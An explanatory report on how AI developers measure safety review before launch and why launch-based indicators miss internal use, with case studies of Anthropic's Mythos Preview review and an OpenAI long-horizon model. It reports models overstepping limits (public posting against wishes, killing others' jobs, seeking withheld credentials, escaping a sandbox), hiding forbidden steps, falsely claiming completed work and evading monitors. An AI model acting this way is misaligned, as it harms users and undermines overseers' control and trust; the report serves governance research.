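# Measuring safety review of frontier AI models before and outside public launch: internal use, early access and gradual rollout

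## What process-health indicators measure, and the steps before a public launch

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test them before public release. Testers look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for ways around a model's safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies describing this work, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

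Process-health indicators measure whether staff carried out a company's written policy properly and on time. They can include the number of days testers had with a model, or the share of required reviews finished before launch. They are a type of key risk indicator, a broader category used in risk management.

### Indicators of capability, harm and process

A key risk indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that, when crossed, warns an organisation that a risk is growing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could use such indicators, drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power. A regulator, or failing that the developer, first sets a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that society will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity over a period of time. In aviation, the US regulator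 allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can observe such a probability directly in a new AI model, so the developer translates the tolerance into two measurable proxies, a key risk indicator for the danger, which in practice is mostly a score for what the model can do, and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work.

An if-then rule joins the two thresholds. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the developer must protect it with a specified level of cyber security to keep the yearly chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. A developer that cannot reach that level halts development until it can. The link between a benchmark score and a probability of damage is the rule's weak point. Campos and colleagues would estimate it by surveying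 experts, and they concede that estimating it remains difficult.

Capability, control and harm indicators describe the model, its safeguards and the outside world. A process-health indicator describes the developer's own work. For cyber risk, a developer might track its model's Cybench score (capability), the number of conversations per month in which users defeat the safeguards (control), the number of real attacks that involved the model (harm) and the number of days testers were given to look for hacking ability (process). The process figure affects how far anyone should trust the capability score. It doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, because a model can pass every review on schedule and still be dangerous.

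A poor review process can make that score look better. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted by METR, treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Testers with less time try fewer prompts, tools and rounds of extra training, so they will tend to find a lower bound. A company that tracked only measured capability could therefore halve its testing and see its risk indicator improve.

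An indicator also needs a threshold to serve as a warning, and thresholds are often missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades developers' safety policies, gave one policy 0% for quantitative thresholds because the graders found none. The policy listed unexpected patterns of use after release as a key risk but scored only 10% on that item because the developer had not set the level at which it would act.

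### Testing time and review completion

Testing time is the number of working days on which testers could use the snapshot that the developer goes on to launch. A snapshot is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. The count starts on the first day that testers have working access and the documentation they need, and it stops when they hand their findings to the person who decides on release. Days without access and days after launch do not count. Days spent on an earlier snapshot are counted separately, unless someone has checked and recorded that the later changes do not affect the test.

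Safety testers often work on versions of a model that never reach the public. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. It had access to several early versions but not the final one, which handled longer inputs and solved some problems better, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Suppose a company sets its minimum at ten working days. Testers get access on day 1 and report on day 15, but on day 8 engineers swap in a snapshot with further training, which the company later launches. The company could truthfully claim three weeks of testing, but the indicator is eight days because testers had the launched version only from day 8. The shortfall goes to a named senior manager who can postpone the launch. Campos and colleagues recommend both elements, a go/no-go rule and a route for rapid escalation. The company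 should set the minimum before it sets the launch date, or it will end up choosing a minimum that fits the date.

Review completion is the share of required reviews completed before launch. A review is complete when its reviewer has signed a conclusion about the configuration that goes public, meaning the snapshot and its safeguards, tools and permissions. Reviews that a manager waived or a reviewer signed late count as required but not complete. The natural threshold is 100%, with any gap escalated before launch.

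If a policy requires eight reviews before launch and staff finish seven, one of them two days after launch, the completion rate is 6/8, or 75%. Averaging across launches can hide this shortfall. A company with four such launches in a quarter, three with every review finished before launch and one at 75%, would report 30 of 32 reviews, or 94%.

The denominator depends on what triggers a review, and companies' published policies differed on this as of December 2025. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind committed to a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. OpenAI's policy covered every frontier model it planned to deploy externally, plus internal-only agents that substantially advanced the capability frontier. Anthropic's trigger was a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Microsoft checked models during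 and after the main stage of training, before deployment, and at least every six months. Two companies could therefore both report 100% after doing quite different amounts of review.

Outsiders also have trouble matching a review to a version. OpenAI published safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for model families, while its API offered dated snapshots. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that an auditor cannot tell which snapshot produced the scores. One name can also cover two versions in use at the same time. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT while its coding product, Codex, kept the July version, though OpenAI did label the two by month in its safety documentation.

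### From training to general release

Both indicators use the public launch as their endpoint. By then, several kinds of users have usually had access to the model. The table follows an imaginary model through a typical sequence of steps. Real developers overlap, reorder or skip some of them.

| Step | Who or what uses the model | Safeguards | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training software and a research team | Refusals unfinished; isolated computing environment | Tools inside training tasks |
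| Evaluation | Safety staff and outside testers | On for some tests, removed for others | Test environments |
| Staff pilot | A small group of employees doing real work | Unfinished; monitoring of sessions | Selected code and documents |
| Broad staff use | Employees across departments | Sometimes looser than the public version | Company code, documents and internal systems |
| Automated research | AI agents, with people checking part of the work | Automated monitoring; limits on actions | Code, training infrastructure, computing power |
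| Partner access | Selected outside organisations | Close to final; contractual limits | The partner's own data and products |
| Gradual rollout | A growing share of users | Launch safeguards; usage caps | Tools in the public product |
| General release | Any eligible user | Full launch safeguards | Tools in the public product |

A model can act during training. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, often with tools, and the training software rewards success. Campos and colleagues want developers to track their indicators from training onward, because an AI model might escape its developer's control while still in training, whereas an aircraft's safety risks emerge once it flies. Developers also keep helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with requests without the usual refusals. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI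 Model Use* that Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots alongside the standard version of a 2026 model during its training.

Evaluators have good reason to want versions of a model both with and without its usual guardrails. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, evidently one without them. Such versions can behave very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. GPT-5's reasoning model took deceptive actions in roughly 4% of Apollo's test runs, and its helpful-only variant did so in 28%. Apollo designed the tests to provoke deception, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. Still, a sevenfold difference between two configurations of one model is a strong reason to record which configuration each review covered.

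In a staff pilot, employees use an unfinished model for real work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions internal use of a pre-final version and monitoring of internal deployments. OpenAI also replayed recent coding sessions with the new model in a simulated environment to estimate how often the model would misbehave. It expects to use this method before future large-scale internal deployments. Use then spreads well beyond the research teams. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 launch announcement that staff were already using the model for support, sales, content moderation and programming.

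The pilot and the broad use are both internal deployment, which means making a model available for real work only inside the organisation that developed it. The definitions collected in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) differ on who may have access. One restricts it to a company's own personnel, and another admits a few outside experts. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify three ways internal deployment differs from public deployment: a different configuration, privileged access and high-stakes uses. According to Delaney and colleagues, privileged access can extend to security controls and to the model weights, the numbers that make up the model.

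In automated research, a model's immediate user is often another piece of software. AI agents write code, run experiments or help train other models, and people supervise only part of the work, or little of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly deploy their highly capable models this way. Agents need wide access for this work, and Delaney and colleagues warn that the agents' pace could strain human oversight. A count of employees with access would miss most of this activity.

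Early access gives selected outside partners a model before, or instead of, general release. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 such partners. A partner may also offer the model to its own users. Microsoft confirmed in the week of GPT-4's launch that its Bing search engine had been running an early version for five weeks (Fortune, 2023), so the public was using the model before OpenAI announced it.

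The launch can also come in stages. OpenAI opened GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers under a usage cap, admitted software developers from a waitlist, and tested image input with a single partner. It attributed the cap and the waitlist to limited computing capacity. A gradual rollout works as a safety measure only if someone examines the results at each stage and can stop or reverse the release.

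### How long the period before launch has lasted

GPT-4 is the usual reference point for a long pre-launch period. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts that month, and launched it on 14 March 2023. The company wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) described some 50 academics and experts probing the model over six months. Delaney and colleagues describe GPT-4 as in internal use for roughly six months, but the technical report supports six months of safety work, and OpenAI did not say when its sales or support staff began using the model.

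In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Several outlets repeated the story, including Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that some evaluators had less than a week. These accounts all rest on what people involved in the testing told one newspaper, so they are a single piece of evidence. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the most detail. It reports that testers had days for the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. It also reports that OpenAI had run specialised misuse tests, which involve extra training of the model, only on older and less capable models, and had tested intermediate checkpoints instead of final versions. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints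 were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient.

The direction of the change is credible because the people who did the work reported it and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's account of its reply, defended the faster pace without denying it. The size of the change is harder to establish. GPT-4's six months cover a whole programme of testing and repair across many versions, while the days for o3 are the time that particular testers had. OpenAI dates its own adversarial testing of GPT-4's launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before release, although it had tested similar versions earlier. If only testing of the launch version counted, GPT-4's testing period might also look short. Automation further complicates the comparison, because a day of testing in 2025 could include more tests than a day in 2022.

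The three-week figure cited for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the length of METR's outside evaluation, not of OpenAI's own testing or its staff's use of the model. Delaney and colleagues caution that internal testing may have lasted longer. They add that recent internal periods are probably shorter than GPT-4's, though their lengths are often unknown. One of the few with public dates, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, lasted at least six weeks. METR noted that if it had found serious risks of sabotage or uncontrolled replication in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access, because those risks apply to internal use and to theft of the model.

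## Why an indicator tied to a launch misses earlier use

Testing time and review completion cover only the period just before a public launch, so neither indicator would have shown that METR received GPT-5 too late to address the risks of internal use.

Suppose staff across a developer start using a new model for real work on 10 March, and in April AI agents built on it begin running training experiments. Testers get the version intended for launch on 1 June and report on 18 June, after 14 working days. Reviewers sign every required review that day, and the company launches the model on 20 June. If the minimum is ten testing days, the developer scores well on both indicators, even though its staff had already been using the model for 100 days when the testers reported.

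### Trigger, unit, clock and population

A launch-based indicator combines four choices: which event starts the record, what unit staff count, how they measure time, and which models they include. Each choice hides something different, so a company that fixes one still has to address the other three.

An indicator tied to a launch records a model only if it launches. If executives in the invented case had cancelled the launch on 1 June, the quarterly figures would have contained nothing about the model, even if staff went on using it every day. This gap matters most for the models that developers find most worrying. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies' safety practices, models crossed thresholds in early 2026 that their own developers judged too consequential for release without robust restrictions. When a company postpones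 or cancels a launch for safety reasons, the model enters the record late or not at all.

An indicator tied to a launch usually counts products, and one product can stand for many configurations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and an unreleased checkpoint for signs of misalignment. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the final launch candidates. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that its public summary had not mentioned them. There may be good reasons for all of this, but a launch count records each case as one tested model. The count is even less informative about internal tools. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out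 that if a company builds a staff tool on a helpful-only model, its users can reach abilities that the public version would refuse to provide. A review of the public product does not cover that tool.

Testing time also leaves out how long other people had the model before launch, because it counts only the days that testers had it. A developer that tests for 14 days and then opens the model to staff gets the same score as one that opens it to staff for three months and then tests for 14 days. Measuring the whole period before launch would not help, because a long wait can mean caution or heavy use. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024. Stix and colleagues commend the delay because OpenAI used the prototype for safety research in the meantime.

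Finally, an indicator tied to a launch covers only models that reach the public. Meta built TestGen-LLM, a code-writing system, for work on Instagram and Facebook and deployed it only internally. TestGen-LLM posed little danger, but more capable models could also be deployed only internally. The company Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep every system it builds before then internal. Launch-based indicators could show no failures at such a developer for years, because it would have no launches to count.

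An indicator's trigger (when records start) and its population (which models they cover) overlap, but each needs a separate fix. A company could start its records at the end of training and still keep them only for models on its product roadmap.

### The 2025 case for governing internal use

Two publications from early 2025 argued that internal use may not be safe. If it were, these measurement faults would matter little.

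The earlier paper, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), begins with ordinary product safety. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale, which is early enough because the main danger is to the customer. METR accepted that this approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption, but a powerful model can also endanger outsiders while its developer only possesses it or uses it in-house.

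Theft is the clearest example of a risk that begins before launch. Someone can steal a model's weights once training ends, so a test shortly before launch does little to reduce this risk. A company can end the risks from public or internal use by taking the model off its public service or telling staff to stop using it. But the risk of theft remains for as long as the company holds the weights without strong security, even if it never trains or runs the model again.

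METR also worried about employees who misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and about AI agents that pursue unintended goals. An agent inside a developer could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. Some of this could happen during training. METR compared AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys a product.

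METR also argued that the public has a right to know what risks it bears from a model, even before launch. If a developer secretly has an unrestricted image generator capable of photorealistic fakes, for example, people won't know to distrust suspicious pictures.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, explains in more detail what makes internal use different. It gives reasons for each of the three points that Kwon and Casper later raised (configuration, access and use).

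Safeguards may be weaker during internal use than after public launch for several reasons. Developers add safety training and filters in stages, and a company can start using a model before any of those stages is complete. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so staff who want full performance have a reason to loosen them. Developers also have less commercial incentive to maintain safeguards when the users are employees, because an embarrassing public failure loses them customers and damages their reputation, while an internal failure may do neither.

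The same model could be more dangerous inside a company than outside because it may have permissions there that a public user misusing a chatbot lacks. Stix and colleagues wrote that an internal system might be able to read, for example, the company's code, its algorithmic secrets and the workings of its oversight tools. It might also write code for training its successors and run it on the company's computing clusters. They doubted that human reviewers would keep up, and Delaney and colleagues later shared that doubt.

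The work that models do inside a company adds to the risk. The authors are most concerned about a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers do not share, doing AI research. Such a model could gather resources and influence later models before anyone noticed. Their other main scenario does not require a misbehaving model. A company that automated its own research could secretly pull far ahead of competitors and governments and accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

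In 2025 there was little evidence for this, as the paper acknowledged. It called its comparison of internal and external safeguards speculative and found no public evidence about which permissions companies granted to internal systems. Its case rests mainly on incentives and on what the work would require. An agent that trains models needs computing power and access to code, whatever its safeguards. The second point seems sound to me even without company data.

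Their forecast that companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves is weaker. They reasoned that a developer gains more from automating its own researchers than from selling access, and that withholding a model also denies it to competitors. By mid-2026 the large developers were still releasing flagship models. Anthropic did restrict Mythos, but it did so because of the model's hacking ability.

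Some evaluators now want review to happen even earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a co-author of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He argued that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from more testing, but that does not make the argument wrong. If he is right, even a review just before staff use would come too late for some risks.

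### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The best public evidence on the order of safety testing and internal deployment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it sent nine companies a survey of 35 questions, three of them about internal deployment. The institute distinguished broad deployment, where many teams have a model for normal use, from development access, where only specific teams test the model or develop it further. It asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad deployment, what level of testing the company requires for broad deployment, and which safeguards apply.

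Five companies returned the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, which had answered in every earlier edition.

| Company | Outside tests finished before or after broad internal use? | Testing required for broad internal use | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After | Chose "other"; described work in progress on evaluations, safeguards and procedures | Monitoring of standard internal coding agents |
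| Meta | Before | No answer published | No answer published |
| Anthropic | Not specified | No answer published | Vary with product, type of harm and use |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | No answer published | No answer published |
| Z.ai | Commissioned no outside tests | Formal requirements, less strict than for external release | Misuse filters, logs kept at least 30 days, analysis of all use, live monitoring |
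| xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No response | No response | No response |

In its summary, the Future of Life Institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how its outside tests relate to internal deployment, but the same report includes a disclosure from Meta. These two of the nine companies gave opposite answers about whether outside testing comes before internal deployment.

OpenAI had also answered "after" in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, but its account of what internal use requires has changed. In 2025 it pointed to extra safeguards for models at or near "Critical" capability, the top level in its safety policy, and said it had no such models. In 2026 it wrote that internal deployment becomes a concern one level lower, at "High" hacking ability, because a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage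 research might then be able to succeed. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, so the concern applies to a model it already has. The safeguard it describes is an AI monitor that reads coding agents' full sessions and alerts the company to suspect actions. This monitoring can catch misbehaviour during use, but it does not replace testing completed before use begins.

Companies' earlier answers varied widely. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, though it kept logs of internal use for at least 30 days. Z.ai, then answering as Zhipu AI, ticked all five safeguards in the survey, including restricted access to helpful-only models. It did not list that restriction in 2026. The survey does not show whether Z.ai dropped the rule or filled in the form differently, and the Institute cannot verify any company's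 answers.

The Institute concluded that OpenAI's late outside testing leaves the period of internal use "largely unassessed", and urged the company to evaluate the risks before broad use. The recommendation is reasonable, but the survey answer supports a narrower finding because the question covered only outside tests. OpenAI may have run its own tests before opening the model to staff. Meta's answer of "before" doesn't show how thorough its tests were or which version they covered.

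Like the companies' own launch figures, the index misses earlier use. Its indicator for dangerous-capability tests covers only external deployments, because the Institute found too little transparency about internal ones. The index ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+, for its broad tests and varied outside testers, and gives Meta a D+. Both grades may be fair overall, but they show that a developer can rank first for risk assessment even when its outside tests finish after broad internal use.

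### Whether a review at launch is enough

A developer could reply that whether testing comes before or after internal use matters less than critics suppose, because testers examine the model eventually, and by then thousands of engineers have spent months finding its faults.

Testing before launch makes sense because launch sharply increases the number of users and gives access to strangers with bad intentions, whereas employees are fewer and the company knows who they are. METR acknowledges that such testing can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime through a model's public interface or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It calls the testing probably necessary and does not want developers to stop.

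Staff use can also produce evidence that formal tests cannot. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Anthropic decided whether Claude Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, it relied partly on a senior official's judgement of how employees worked with the model and did not use its task-based tests. It is hard to find out whether a model could replace a senior researcher without letting some researchers use it, so a rule that every review must finish before any employee uses the model would block some of the evidence reviewers need.

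The reply is weaker on timing. A review in June can stop a launch, but it cannot recover weights stolen in April or undo an agent's sabotage of a training run. OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the misaligned tendencies or long-range autonomy needed for such sabotage or for copying itself out of the company, so testing that model late with outside testers may have done little harm. But a company has to test a model to learn this, and early testing is valuable for the models that do have those tendencies or that autonomy.

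Even at launch, testers may not examine the same model that the company used internally. They may never see the helpful-only version behind a staff tool, the permissions of a research agent, or a model that the company decides not to release.

Ordinary staff use is also a poor substitute for testing. Stix and colleagues warn that companies that rely on it to learn about a model tend to find safety problems only after something fails, when employees have already built the model into their work. Most employees are trying to finish a task and have no reason to probe for dangerous abilities. A scheming model would by definition try to hide its aims from them, and very few people may be watching when research is automated.

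Staff use can count as testing if someone decides beforehand what to look for, keeps and reads the records, and has the authority to stop the use. That describes a pilot with a small group, or "development access" in the survey's terms. It is compatible with METR's proposed minimum from 2025, which was to test for dangerous capabilities before internal use becomes widespread.

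## Review before staff use a new model

METR proposes that developers should, at a minimum, test a model for dangerous capabilities before internal use becomes widespread. This testing only helps if someone reads the results and can keep the model away from staff. Some developers now have a review that meets both conditions.

### What reviewers decide

The reviewers decide whether a particular snapshot of the model, with specified tools, permissions and safeguards, may begin real work for a specified group of users. They need the results of tests run during training, new tests of how the model behaves with the access it is about to get, a list of that access, and a plan for monitoring what the model does. They can then refuse, approve, or approve with limits, such as a pilot group of 50 people or a ban on tools that let the model act without a person confirming each step.

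The most urgent tests before internal use differ somewhat from those before a launch, because the more pressing worry inside a company is what the model might do with the systems it can reach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025) included a middle answer for companies that, before broad internal use, had finished only the outside tests on hacking, scheming, and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. At least one company chose that answer. Doing these tests first is sensible for a developer that cannot finish every test in time.

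Someone also has to be able to enforce the decision. If staff can use a snapshot as soon as the training software saves it, the reviewers can only ask them to stop. A technical block that a named person must lift keeps staff from using the snapshot until the decision is made.

The approval record should include the model snapshot, its permissions, the tests, the questions the tests left open, the name of the person who decided, and the date or event that ends the approval. Two cases from 2026 show why the open questions and the expiry matter.

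### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to give staff a snapshot of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early snapshots could therefore go straight into agentic coding tools, in which a model runs commands and edits files largely on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the company added a review step for this model because signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems once it could interact with them.

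For 24 hours, Anthropic limited the first deployable version to a small testing group and kept it out of Claude Code and other agentic staff tools. People from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. One was an automated audit, in which a second AI model tested the new one in simulated situations and a judge model scored its behaviour. The team also ran the audit while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

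The team also looked for concealed or dangerous abilities. It checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on capability tests, how well the model could evade safeguards, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down. The team replayed a week of requests that staff had made to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

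The team combined its findings into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before they lifted the block. Anthropic describes no role in that decision for its board or for anyone outside the company. Research leaders have an interest in getting a more capable model to their staff, so a board might reasonably ask for a second approval from someone without that interest.

The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of acting on it. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor detecting them, and its stronger unwritten reasoning made it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving a readable trace. It also sometimes claimed to have carried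 out steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Staff got the model on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic later called the exercise a coarse go/no-go check and listed its flaws. The team should have rehearsed its tests on an even earlier snapshot to find technical problems in advance. More seriously, it had not stress-tested the model enough in long agentic sessions, which were its main concern. The auditing model has difficulty simulating very long sessions. Giving only a few people access also limited the variety of tasks the model was used for, and the short window focused attention on the most blatant failures.

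The other difficulty was that the worst behaviours are rare. Suppose a model does something serious in one session out of 10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. The audit in Anthropic's system card has 2,300 sessions per model, which would give a chance of about 21%. Reaching 95% would take roughly 30,000 sessions. If each session lasted eight hours, the team would have to run 10,000 at once to finish in a day. Testers can improve their odds by building situations where the model is more likely to misbehave, as Anthropic's do, but then they have to guess which situations will matter.

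### What monitored use revealed

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after staff received it, and offered it only to selected partners. By then the company had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment. According to Anthropic, the 24-hour review caught none of the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only during monitored use afterwards.

In one incident, an employee asked the model to prepare some code-related material, and the model posted it on a public site against the employee's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite a warning to be careful. Early versions searched for credentials that staff had chosen not to give them. During a behavioural test, a simulated user told a version already in internal use to break out of a restricted computer. It did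 so, and then published details of how it had done it without being asked. On rare occasions, early versions took steps that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and tried to hide them.

Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The most severe incidents all involved early versions, and the company changed its training several times in response. It judged the risk manageable. But it admitted that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff, and wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

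The reviewers' central finding held up. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. But much of the review had looked for hostile aims and concealed abilities, while the incidents happened mostly because a technically skilled model with broad access was too eager to complete its tasks. A model can pass tests for hostile aims and concealed abilities and still behave this way.

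On 24 February, a review-completion figure for Anthropic's board would have shown that one review was required and that it was completed and signed before the model's first general use by staff. That would have been useful to the board, because under the company's previous practice there would have been no separate decision to record. The figure would not have shown that the review lasted one day, that it had barely tested long sessions, or that the approved model was good at carrying out side tasks unnoticed.

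The review might also have been out of date within weeks. Staff used a series of versions as Anthropic changed the training, and the system card describes the 24-hour review for only the first. Anthropic has promised to repeat the review for future models, but not for each substantially changed snapshot. The board would see full coverage throughout if it counted by model, but would have to ask what evidence supported each later version if it counted by snapshot.

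Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before deployment remains necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. They would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and "recurrent authorization", meaning permission that must be repeatedly renewed. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, which matters because a good score is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough, alongside its other evidence, to trust its overall assessment.

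The case for renewable permission is strong, since every severe incident came after a single approval. But monitoring cannot fully replace review before use, because staff learned about the public posts only after the model had made them. Where the model's weights could be stolen, a company needs to be able to block use before it starts, and a day of testing for that risk is much better than none.

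### Whether the February Risk Report should have covered the model

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. Under the third version, adopted in February 2026, the company publishes regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models. The first appears to have come out on 24 February, the day staff got access to Mythos Preview. The most capable model discussed in that report was Claude Opus 4.6.

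The policy's scope clause requires a Risk Report to cover every publicly deployed model and any internally deployed model that Anthropic determines "could pose significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". So whether the report should have included Mythos Preview depends on the order of events that day and on what Anthropic had determined about its risks.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence based on the clause's wording. If staff got the model later on the day the report came out, the model was not yet internally deployed when the report was released. Even if staff got the model first, the clause leaves the judgement to the company, whose reviewers had just found no coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying incidents had not happened yet. When Anthropic assessed the model's misalignment risk in April, it called the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models,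 and it could argue that a small increase from a low level is not "significant".

The case against the omission is that Anthropic was already worried about the model. It had held a model back from staff tools for the first time because of the harm this one might do inside the company. Its reviewers had also found that the model was better than its predecessor at evading a monitor. Anthropic later wrote that "Risk Reports cover all of our models at the time of publication", which is broader than the scope clause. A reader who took that sentence literally would have assumed in late February that Anthropic's staff had no model stronger than Opus 4.6.

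The evidence supports the view that the report should have mentioned the model, even if only in a paragraph saying that staff were about to receive it and that a fuller assessment would follow, but it doesn't establish a breach of the policy. In the system card's account of the release decision, Anthropic gives the date the model became available internally but does not explain why the report left it out.

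Under the policy's other relevant clause, if Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. Anthropic did this on 7 April. But the duty applied only on release, so neither clause required the company to publish anything about Mythos Preview during the six weeks in which its staff were discovering the problems. A board could fix this by tying the update to the date when staff first use a model broadly, so that nobody would have to decide whether the extra risk was significant enough to mention.

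### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar surprise with a model built to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

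When this model hit a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. During an internal evaluation, it was told to post its results only in the company's chat system, but under the benchmark's public rules, entrants were to post on an open code-sharing site. The model followed the public rules and got past restrictions meant to prevent outside access. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and deliberately worked around a control that had blocked its first attempt.

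OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. Evaluations designed for shorter tasks gave the model fewer chances to persist. Many safety controls also judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to something nobody would have approved. Anthropic had found the same weakness a few months earlier, when its auditors could not simulate sessions long enough to be realistic.

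OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so it trained the model to retain them. It built a monitor that reviews the whole session, can pause the work, and prompts the user to look more closely. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

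Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI gives no figures, the model does not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, and catching known failures is little evidence that the safeguards would catch unknown ones. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That is more informative because the model was doing real work again, although it depends on how much of the model's activity the monitor covers.

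OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine testing with limited use, monitoring and the ability to stop. The company has a commercial interest in promoting the idea of learning by deploying. But in this case it limited the use, read the records and withdrew the model when it had to, so the staff use did work as a form of testing.

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating at the time. The leak was a technique for training small language models faster, and its spread probably did no harm. If the model had published customer data or a security flaw instead, withdrawing the model from staff would also have come too late to keep others from seeing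 it.

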